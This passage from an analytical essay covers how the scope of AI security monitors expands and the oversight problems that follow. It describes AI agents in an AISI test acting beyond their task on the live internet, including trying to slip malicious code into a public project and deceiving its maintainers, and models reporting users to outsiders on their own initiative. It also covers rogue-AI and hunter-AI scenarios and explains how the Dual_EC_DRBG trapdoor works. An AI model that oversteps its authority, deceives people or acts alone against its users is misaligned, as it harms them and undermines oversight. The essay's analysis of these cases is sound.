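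An AI defender's scope can expand without anything malfunctioning. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) borrow a method from safety engineering that treats an accident as a loss of control over a whole system, including its people and organisations. They stress that each AI in such a system might operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. One of their worked examples is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. On this view, testing only whether the classifier works would miss the problem, because the people who set its scope are also part of the system.

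### Five settings that change a defender's scope

A hospital group, for example, might install a monitor to catch AI agents stealing patient records. The monitor's operator can widen its scope in at least five ways, each of which is a small change.

A monitor's scope expands most obviously when someone adds to the list of categories it flags. For example, an administrator adds "unauthorised disclosure of internal information", and the monitor starts to flag a nurse who is using an AI assistant to draft a complaint to the regulator. The complaint may well contain internal information, so the alert is accurate under the new list.

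Changing the alert threshold changes how much evidence the monitor needs to raise an alert, but not the categories it covers. Even a small cut can greatly increase the number of alerts, as Olickel's data showed. An operator can also lower the threshold for one department or one person, which comes close to putting them on a watch list. Operators have to revisit thresholds as models and users change, and OpenAI has promised the Canadian government that it will periodically reassess the ones it uses for violent activity. The promise is sensible, but it also gives the company a regular opportunity to flag more or less activity without changing its written policy.

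Many monitors now use a reasoning model that applies a policy written in ordinary language to each case. Changing "is copying patient records" to "appears to be preparing to copy patient records" in the policy shifts the monitor's target from acts to intentions. To make a similar change at the NSA or the Justice Department, lawyers would have had to write a memorandum and then persuade the analysts to follow it.

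The data linked to a monitor determines whom its alerts are about. Once the operator links the hospital's monitor to the staff directory, an alert about a software agent becomes an alert about an employee. OpenAI's reviewers look at a user's behaviour over time, and the company tries to find and ban the other accounts of anyone it bans. It has a good reason, since a message that seems harmless alone can look alarming beside twenty others, but each link turns a judgment about one message into a judgment about a person.

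An AI defender's tool permissions determine what it can do after it detects a problem. A monitor that could only open a ticket might later be allowed to suspend an account, and then to lock a hospital ward's computers. ChatGPT is undergoing a mild version of this expansion. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that the system will be able to end chats in which someone appears to fixate on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats.

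Some of these changes attract more attention than others. Lawyers will probably read a new category before it takes effect. Engineers may treat a lower threshold as routine tuning, and access that a manager grants for one investigation can stay in place after the investigation ends. Version-control software can record every edit, which would give a future inquiry like the Church Committee's better evidence than many of the FBI's files did, but only if the operator keeps the record and an outsider can read it.

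### Why a wider mandate makes a monitor look better

Operators also have an innocent reason to widen a defender's scope, because rare threats make even a very good detector look bad. Suppose a monitor screens 100 million sessions a day, and in 100 of them someone is using an AI agent to break into a network. If the monitor catches 99% of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it produces 99 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones a day, so about one alert in a thousand is correct.

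If each alert took five minutes to check, checking them all would take more than a thousand people working full time, and each person would see a real attack only about once every ten working days. The reviewers would soon stop taking alerts seriously, and the manager would have to defend a system whose alerts were false 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose the operator adds a common offence, such as petty fraud, which occurs in 10,000 sessions a day. The monitor detects it equally well, and its overall false positive rate does not change.

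| | Attacks only | Attacks and petty fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions the monitor should flag | 100 | 10,100 |
| True alerts | 99 | 9,999 |
| False positives | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| Network attacks caught | 99 | 99 |

Adding petty fraud raises the share of correct alerts about ninetyfold, but the monitor catches no more attacks than before. It is slightly worse at its original job, because anyone looking for the 99 attacks must now search through about 110,000 alerts. Engineers might add petty fraud in an afternoon. For 9% of alerts to be correct with attacks as the only target, they would have to cut the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.001%, which might take years, if they could manage it at all.

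This example leaves out any false positives added by the wider scope, which favors the wider monitor. If petty fraud needs a separate detector with the same false positive rate, the number of false positives doubles to about 200,000 and the share of correct alerts falls to 4.8%, which is still nearly fifty times the original share.

Real systems filter flags before they reach a person. Suppose that a second AI reviewer discards 99% of the false positives and keeps 99% of the true alerts. If the system looks only for attacks, 98 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones remain. About 9% are correct, and a small team could check them all. This is a strong argument for layered monitoring, provided the two stages make different mistakes, which similar models may not. But managers still have an incentive to widen the system's mandate, because doing so improves the figures they can show a board. If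 the system also looks for petty fraud, the team receives about 9,900 true alerts and the same 1,000 false ones, and the share of correct alerts rises to 91%.

Petty fraud may be worth catching, and an operator could openly decide to do so. But an overall success rate cannot show whether a defender is doing the work that justified its access. Similarly, CHAOS wrote far more for the FBI than for the officials whose question it was supposed to answer, so a count of its output would have made it look very productive.

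### Police referrals by AI companies

AI companies already run monitors whose alerts can lead to an arrest. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* disclosed that when the company detected users planning to harm others, a small team reviewed their conversations. If the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI might tell the police. It was not referring users who talked about harming themselves to the police, because ChatGPT conversations are so private.

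In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account. After a human review, the company banned the account's owner but did not go to the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026, that person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, two days after several ministers had met the company (O'Leary, 2026). The letter also said that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public.

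By this time OpenAI had loosened its criteria so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before the company would consider violence imminent. O'Leary wrote in the letter that, under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. O'Leary also promised direct points of contact with the Canadian police, which the ministers had requested.

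That account is the strongest argument for referral, since a report might have saved lives. But it is a weak test of the new criteria, because it shows only that they would have caught one person now known to be dangerous. Nobody has published how many harmless people they would also have caught, and with hundreds of millions of users, there could easily be many.

Human review is supposed to keep an AI defender's scope small. In the process that OpenAI described in an April 2026 post, automated tools flag a conversation and trained staff read it in context. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria and, in difficult cases, the advice of mental health experts. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Its 2025 post specified serious physical harm. The change may mean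 little, because OpenAI still reserves the deeper investigation for signs of potentially serious harm and neither post is an operating manual. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI mentions no appeal against a referral to the police, and a user would probably learn of a referral too late for an appeal to help.

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement agencies. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of cases that led to charges. Readers therefore cannot tell from the total how fast referrals are growing, although the looser criteria make growth likely, or whether referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, as OpenAI says they are. The company has promised a public report every six months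 from early 2027 but has not committed to particular statistics.

The individual cases vary in strength. In one that seems to show monitoring at its best, OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had described to ChatGPT plans to rape and kill a former girlfriend. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that the woman had kept screenshots of his threats and harassment, so the police had evidence from outside the chats. The man pleaded guilty to three felony charges in August and received eight years' probation.

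A Brazilian case is harder to judge. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the authorities held a farmer for 54 days on suspicion of planning to kill his son and attack police officers. He denies guilt. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer objects that investigators received only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's answers. The police in the Florida case also saw one side of the conversation. This can mislead investigators, because the chatbot's answers may show that it suggested the violent theme or that the two were writing a story.

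Anthropic also refers users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, October 2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman who had allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the chats, an employee judged the threat credible, and the company informed the local police. According to the sheriff, the woman said she had used Claude like a diary, so she may not have expected a person to read her messages. She is charged with making a written threat, a serious felony in Florida.

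By the strict definition, this expansion is partly mission creep. The purpose has stayed the same, the 2025 policy already included referral, and OpenAI has published successive versions of its rules, which is far more than the FBI did. But O'Leary's letter presented the looser criteria as a change OpenAI had already made, and no outside body had to approve it. The ministers who did have influence were pushing for more referrals, which was understandable two weeks after a massacre, but nobody with similar influence was speaking for the people the company might report by mistake.

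Referral could grow much further. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. American law requires companies to report such material when they learn of it, and software can match known images against a database. Matching can't distinguish a sincere threat from a bad joke, so a legal duty to report violent talk on a similar scale would produce far more mistakes. OpenAI's exemption for people at risk of self-harm is also voluntary, and the 2025 post said the company was "currently" not referring them.

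### Models that report users on their own initiative

In all these cases a person at the company decided to call the police. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that a model might contact the authorities without a person deciding to. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes scenarios in which the model came across evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. When testers had given it tools such as email and a command line and told it to act boldly or take initiative, it often locked users out of systems or wrote to journalists and the authorities. In one test it emailed the US Food and Drug Administration about apparent plans to falsify clinical trial results.

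The wrongdoing in the test was fictional and the instructions encouraged independence, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic thought that intervening might be appropriate in principle but warned that the model could do so wrongly if someone gave it incomplete or misleading information. An agent may have only the files it happened to open to go on, whereas a human employee who finds a suspicious spreadsheet can ask a colleague or wait a week.

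In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that automatically probes models for worrying behaviour, and used it to place models from several companies inside fictional organisations. The models sometimes tried to report conduct that was plainly harmless in the scenario, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. They seem to have responded more to a scenario's resemblance to a scandal than to any harm. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of reporting varied widely between model families. Telling a model to act morally raised the rate substantially, while giving it more tools and a detailed workflow lowered it, apparently because the model then had other obvious things to do.

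Anthropic has since asked its model Claude to more or less rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation. The request is in the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which sets out how it wants Claude to behave. Claude can still raise concerns with the people it works for, or decline to continue. Anthropic's reasons are practical: it does not yet consider Claude's judgement good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for dealing with reports from an AI.

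This rule seems right for a general assistant, though a model that follows it will sometimes stay quiet about a real crime. An AI defender is different because its operator wants it to look for wrongdoing and report it. The instructions that made Claude Opus 4 most likely to act alone resemble those someone might naturally write for a security agent. If an operator tells such an agent to protect the organisation and use its initiative, the model has to work out its own mandate.

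### When an agent can do more than its task allows

A cybersecurity test in July 2026 showed how far an agent can go when nobody has spelled out the limits of its task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

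The agents were test subjects, not deployed defenders. AISI had asked them to attack a simulated network and had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking. The incident matters for defenders because the agents could do more than anyone meant them to do. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, but that access also let them contact strangers.

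Bhushan calls this an authority failure, unlike a containment failure, in which an agent breaks through a barrier. Ordinary access controls can miss an authority failure because they check whether an agent may use a connection, not whether a particular use serves its assigned task. The problem gets worse when work passes from a person to an application, then to an agent, then to a tool, because the original purpose can get lost while the access remains. A layered monitor works similarly. If its investigating agent holds broad credentials, every flag starts a process that has those credentials and a vague instruction to find out more.

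AISI's account of the causes points to a sixth way scope can grow, in which a more capable model can do much more with the same permissions. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An operator who upgrades the model inside a defender without changing any settings may therefore widen the defender's powers considerably, and the change log would show only a new version number.

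Other causes were more specific to the test. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. Some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed this instruction. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour.

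Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs, out of the 43 in which AISI used it. That is about one run in five, but it is not a reliable estimate of how likely such a model is to misbehave, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind. AISI also could not say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario, or how likely such behaviour is outside a test. It still concluded that the behaviour was possible, sustained and new, and that this alone deserved attention.

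## Defensive powers that can be used to attack

Much of the access a defender needs can also be used to attack, like the internet connection that AISI gave its test agents. Someone must find a flaw, and usually show that it is real, before it can be repaired. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge awarded points for inputs that triggered a flaw as well as for patches, and an input that crashes a program is often a large part of an attack on it. A defender deep inside a hospital's network has a map of the machines, working credentials for many of them and permission to change their settings. Whoever controls the defender, lawfully or not, could use all of this against the hospital.

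Anyone who finds a security flaw may have to choose between fixing it and exploiting it, because a fixed flaw is useless for spying. When one organization both defends systems and spies, it makes that choice privately, and the people who depend on the fix may never learn that a choice was made. The NSA is the best-documented example. It eavesdrops, protects the American government's most sensitive systems, and advises on the cryptography that everyone else uses.

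### A random number generator with a hidden relation

It makes sense for one agency to both protect and break codes, since people who break codes know best how they fail. In the 1970s the NSA advised IBM on the Data Encryption Standard, whose inner tables resisted an attack that academics published only around 1990. But the NSA also persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough. This left the standard open to anyone who could afford to try every key, which in the 1970s probably meant the NSA itself. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found such a key in 56 hours.

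The agency's later work on random numbers damaged its reputation more. Encryption software needs keys that nobody can guess, and it usually makes them with a generator that turns a secret starting number into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys, however strong the cipher is.

In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptographic standards and must by law consult the NSA, recommended four such generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It uses points on an elliptic curve, where a rule for addition combines two points to give a third. Adding together s copies of a point Q gives a point written sQ. A computer can find sQ from s and Q almost instantly, but nobody knew a practical way to find s from Q and sQ.

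The standard fixes two points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s and repeats two steps:

1. It outputs the horizontal coordinate of sQ, without the first 16 bits.
2. It replaces s with the horizontal coordinate of sP.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person sees one output, reconstructs the point sQ from it, and multiplies by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

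The horizontal coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number, so the observer can now compute everything the generator will produce.

The same trick works with ordinary numbers. Let Q be 5 and P be 15, so that d is 3. If the secret s is 7, the visible product sQ is 35 and the next secret, sP, is 105. Someone who knows d can multiply 35 by 3 to get 105 without ever learning s. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find d by dividing 15 by 5, but nobody knew how to do this division on the curve, so only the person who made the points would know d. The 16 missing bits hardly protect the secret, because they leave only 65,536 possibilities. About half of these match no point on the curve, and a computer can quickly test the rest against the generator's next output.

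A designer can dispel this suspicion by deriving Q from a public recipe, such as a scrambled version of a well-known phrase, which prevents the designer from choosing a Q with a known d, but the NSA did not do this. When John Kelsey of NIST asked in 2004 where Q came from, Don Johnson, who was working on the standard, replied that it was in essence the public half of a random key pair. Johnson added that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea of generating Q openly and that he could not discuss it in public. The email became public only after Snowden's disclosures.

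Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft gave the public warning in August 2007, in a short talk at a cryptography conference. They had chosen their own constants, kept d, and found that they could predict the rest of the output from 32 bytes. They explicitly said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. NIST left the standard in place. Users could generate their own points, but a product had to use the NSA's points to receive federal certification.

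In September 2013 news organisations reported, citing Snowden's documents, that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included covertly influencing the design of commercial products. The New York Times linked the programme to the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG and quoted an internal memo in which the NSA described becoming the standard's sole editor. Within days NIST advised against using the generator. It dropped the generator from its draft guidance in April 2014 and formally withdrew it in June 2015. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default in one of RSA's toolkits. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

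Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept the secret value d, and the agency has not admitted doing so, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. The generator was slow and had known statistical flaws, and the most natural reason to prefer it was the possible trapdoor that Shumow and Ferguson had found. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's director of research, wrote that the agency should have dropped its support for the generator as soon as researchers discovered that a trapdoor was possible.

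### How outsiders took over the design at Juniper

Intelligence officers use the phrase "nobody but us" for a weakness that only their own side can exploit. Dual_EC_DRBG seemed to fit that description well, because an outsider would have had to solve the problem that nobody could solve to exploit the NSA's constants. The attack on Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, showed how an outsider could avoid that problem.

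Juniper added the generator to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008, using its own Q. The software was supposed to pass the output through a second generator, which would have hidden the numbers an attacker needed, but a programming error caused it to skip that step. In 2012 intruders got into the source code and replaced Juniper's Q with another, for which they presumably knew the matching d. The firewalls ran just as before, and Juniper did not announce that it had found unauthorised code until December 2015.

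Stephen Checkoway and colleagues reconstructed the attack in 2016. When two firewalls set up an encrypted connection, each uses its random number generator to produce one number that it sends unencrypted and another that it keeps secret. An eavesdropper who knew d could use the unencrypted number to recover the generator's state, compute the secret number and read the traffic without touching either machine. The researchers confirmed this by installing a Q whose d they knew. Bloomberg News reported in 2021 that a hacking group linked to the Chinese government had made the 2012 change, and that Juniper had originally adopted the generator because the Pentagon, a customer, insisted on it.

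Juniper had already shipped a product whose security depended on one replaceable number, so the intruders did not need the NSA's secret. An AI defender has many settings like this. For example, if a monitor stops any program whose signature appears on a central list, an intruder who can edit the list can stop any program they choose, everywhere the monitor runs. The better the defender is at stopping programs, the more an intruder gains by controlling the list.

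In December 2013, a presidential review group recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency. The White House did not adopt the recommendation, and in 2016 the NSA integrated its defensive and offensive staff more closely, arguing that each learned from the other. Since 2019 it has had a distinct cybersecurity directorate, under the same director as the offensive staff.

### Deciding whether to disclose a flaw

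Governments face the same choice far more often with software flaws than with standards. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the manufacturer can report it so that everyone gets a patch, or keep it for breaking into foreign computers, which leaves everyone exposed. The United States decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter that the White House published in 2017.

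The agency that holds the flaw submits it to a board with members from about ten departments and agencies, including Homeland Security, Commerce, the CIA and the Pentagon. The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations against how widely people use the product, how badly an attacker could hurt them and how likely others are to find the flaw. Members try to agree and vote if they can't, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board favours disclosure, the government aims to tell the manufacturer within seven working days. The board reviews the flaws it has kept secret every year.

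This is more than most governments have published, and it gives departments that represent businesses and hospitals a vote. But the NSA runs the process's secretariat, and the charter exempts some flaws that the government obtained under agreements with foreign partners or private sellers. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, considers the process biased. Outsiders cannot easily check this. In its first public figures, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that the board had decided in earlier years to keep, but it did not report how many it was still holding.

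EternalBlue shows the harm that can follow from a wrong decision to keep a software flaw secret. This was the NSA's name for a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, which former officials told The Washington Post the agency had used for more than five years. After learning that somebody had stolen the tool, the NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. Many organisations had still not installed the patch in May, when the WannaCry worm used the tool to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Earlier disclosure would have given them years to install the patch instead of two months, though some would no doubt still have failed to do so.

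The case for keeping software flaws secret depends heavily on how often other people find the same flaws. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 flaws in 2017 and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed only 5.7% of a typical stockpile in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used different data that year and put the rate at 15 to 20%. Neither estimate is a good guide to 2026. If several companies' models can search the same code in an afternoon, a flaw that one of them finds is much less likely to stay secret, and the case for fixing it promptly is stronger.

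An AI company whose defensive system finds software flaws will have to decide who sees them first, without a board or charter to govern the decision. Its customers will want patches, but some of its government customers may prefer to see the flaws before they are patched.

### Cleaning other people's computers

A defender can also repair somebody else's network, which means breaking into it. The FBI has done this several times since 2021.

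| Announced | Machines in the US | What the FBI did | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers | Deleted "web shells", back doors that hackers had installed | The original flaw and any other malware |
| January 2024 | Hundreds of home and small-office routers in the "KV botnet" | Deleted the malware and cut the routers off from its controllers | Old routers, which lost the added protection when restarted |
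| January 2025 | About 4,258 computers infected with PlugX | Sent the malware's own self-delete command | Any infected USB drives |

Each operation responded to hackers whom American officials or Microsoft linked to the Chinese government. The legal basis was Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which since December 2016 has let one judge approve remote searches of hacked computers in five or more court districts, so the FBI could reach hundreds of owners with a single warrant. The FBI acted without asking the owners first and told them afterwards, by email where it could find an address and otherwise through their internet providers. In 2021 a judge allowed it to delay notice for up to 30 days.

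The FBI kept its technical actions narrow. In 2021 it deleted specific files from servers but did not patch the servers, even though hackers could return through the same vulnerability. In the PlugX case, French police and the security company Sekoia had worked out how to send the self-delete command from a server they controlled, and the FBI tested the command before using it. No serious damage has come to light. An owner whose server failed that week might not have linked the failure to the FBI, but the commands were so limited that they probably did no serious damage.

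The Welchia worm had a very similar aim to the FBI's 2021 operation. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. A week later, an unknown programmer released Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer and searched for others to infect. It was programmed to delete itself after a set date in 2004. On paper, it gave a more complete repair than the FBI did.

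To find new machines, however, each copy sent test messages as fast as it could, and thousands of copies together overloaded their networks. Air Canada's check-in systems slowed down. In September, the State Department's system for checking visa applicants against terrorist and criminal records went down for several hours. The worm also got into cash machines at two banks. The worm's author had no list of computers to repair, no way to see what was going wrong and no way to call it back.

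The servers kept running because the FBI chose machines one by one and sent each a command whose effect it knew, not because it had a warrant. Welchia, whose author had no warrant, selected its own targets and copied itself to them. An AI defender that spreads by itself would be closer to Welchia, even if it were legally authorized.

### AI that hunts other AI

RAND has studied defenders that would spread in this way. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes an extreme emergency in which an AI outside human control has copied itself around the world and threatens the survival of the US government or large numbers of people. The paper examines how the United States could respond alone and at short notice.

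Two of the options do not use AI, and neither is attractive. One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to destroy electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150. Nobody can be sure how much equipment would fail, and to other nuclear powers the explosions would look exactly like a first strike. The other option is to shut down the internet, for instance through the 12 organisations that run the root of its address system, nine of which are American. But that system turns names into numbers for human convenience, and a capable AI could use the numbers directly.

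Vermeer finds AI tools more promising than the other two options, though highly speculative. "Digital vermin" would be programs designed to copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power, as Welchia did by accident, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would need advanced hacking ability and the ability to modify themselves, and ideally a kill switch so that people could get their computers back afterwards. Vermeer treats the switch as optional, partly because recovery might be a secondary concern and partly because the rogue AI could find the switch and use it against the vermin. This is reasonable if the goal is to defeat the rogue AI, but it would also give designers a respectable argument for leaving out the one feature meant to stop the tool when its job is done.

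"Hunter/killer AI" would break into infected systems to find and remove a rogue AI. It would have to be strong enough to beat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control, or at least sharing human aims. Vermeer doubts that it could do both. A hunter that had to wait for permission or stay within set limits might lose to a rogue AI without those restrictions. If the hunter's designers removed them, they would be releasing a second AI with the skills that made the first one dangerous.

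The paper itself offers a fair reply to this. A rogue AI would have to scavenge computing power from machines it had broken into, while a government could give its hunter whole data centres. If extra computing power translates into ability, a restrained hunter might still win. It is an open question whether it does translate in a fight against an opponent that only needs to survive somewhere, and nobody can run a realistic test of the whole system in advance.

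Knowing what to hunt would also be difficult. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played the President's senior security advisers during a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. They favoured very different, incompatible responses depending on whether they believed China, terrorists or a rogue AI was responsible. They wanted a way to identify compromised systems quickly, track them and shut them down. They also noted that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks to learn what the AI was doing.

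A hunter program that worked worldwide would enter foreign computers, including military ones. The engineers defending those computers would see an unknown program with advanced hacking skills that spreads and kills other software. The rogue AI would fit the same description, so they would probably fight the hunter too. The only remedy is to agree on procedures with other governments beforehand. Vermeer also has more confidence in prior coordination, and in preventing the emergency, than in any of the tools.

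### Sabotage as deterrence

Some strategists would make attacks on AI systems a standing part of national defence, even before any has escaped. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states deter one another from racing for dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage the leading state's AI projects. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

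Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that a state that built AI far beyond human ability might overpower its rivals or lose control of the system, and that either outcome would threaten everyone else. Rivals would therefore rather disrupt the project than let it finish. They could start by quietly corrupting a training run, move on to cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb it as a last resort. Since large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, every state should expect such attacks and hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this situation already existed, and wanted governments to make it more stable by spelling out the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

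The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone will notice, whereas this proposal requires a state to strike before its rival crosses a threshold. The state would have to rely on intelligence about software, and overestimating or underestimating the rival's progress could be disastrous. Much AI progress also comes from ideas, which destroying a facility would not erase. The proposal does rightly recognize that a state that feels seriously threatened may resort to sabotage even without a doctrine for it.

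To make a threat of sabotage credible, a state needs access to its rival's data centres before a crisis, and the rival cannot tell whether the intruder wants to deter, steal or attack. American officials said the hackers behind the KV botnet were preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure in a future conflict, and treated that preparation as hostile. A state that relies on sabotage also has a reason to keep quiet about flaws in the chips, cooling controls and software that data centres use. Its own companies buy much of the same equipment, so keeping quiet would leave them exposed too.

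### The December 2026 dispute over cryptography research

AI companies now face the same conflict that the NSA has between its two tasks. As late as July 2026, they could write fairly freely about broken cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use.

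*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models, that they were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had, but *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, states that all three did. One source said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's research had nearly stopped in November.

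On 2 December the NSA and other agencies publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which seems to be a mild objection to one.

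The NSA may want much more than a pause. Reuters describes draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users can do, and let the agency see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them, and the matter was still unsettled as of 7 December.

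The government has a serious case. A method for breaking widely used encryption could expose bank transfers, medical records and state secrets at once, and officials fear that China could steal the work from companies that largely police their own security. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what. VandeHei also thinks the officials have been sensible and proactive. The NSA deserves credit for warning the public sooner than the companies had expected, since it did not warn the public about EternalBlue until somebody had stolen the tool.

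Critics think the restrictions will fail. Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and expects foreign companies to continue the research. One source in Geo News estimated Anthropic's delay at nearly two months, while Chinese models are, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. The other source said that some foreign cryptographers could lose the right to read their own work if it is classified. The American government tried to control encryption software in the 1990s and eventually gave up.

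A first look would also give the NSA knowledge it could use for both defense and spying. The agency could use a new weakness to speed up repairs or to read foreign traffic until the repairs arrived, and the companies that found the weakness might not be free to say which. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that the companies reported. No public information answers this, but it is a fair question after Dual_EC_DRBG, and it arises because the agency does more than defend.

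The proposed rules also come close to mission creep. Protecting the nation's secrets from code-breakers is plainly within the NSA's mandate, but policing private research is not obviously so. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptography. Such a change needs a fresh, open decision, and nobody would have made one if the rules took effect through private requests that companies felt unable to refuse. Congress could make that decision, and could also give the first look to a body with no interest in leaving flaws unfixed.

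Secrecy gives defenders some time, but probably not much. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, so a third laboratory, in any country, may well do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own vulnerable cryptography several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Most hospitals, banks and government offices have fewer engineers and older equipment, and still do not know which of their algorithms are weak.

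## How secrecy disables oversight

The secrecy that keeps a guardian's methods from attackers usually keeps its conduct from its supervisors too. The economics of crime offers a simple way to see what this does. A person who is tempted to misuse a power will hold back if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that somebody detects the misuse, F is the penalty that follows, and G is what the person stands to gain. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of crime on this comparison in 1968.

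Suppose an official could gain $10,000 by misusing a database but would lose a career worth $200,000 if caught. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $20,000, which should be enough to deter the official. If secrecy cuts that chance to 1%, the expected penalty drops to $2,000. Deterrence would then require a penalty above $1 million, which few employers or courts could impose.

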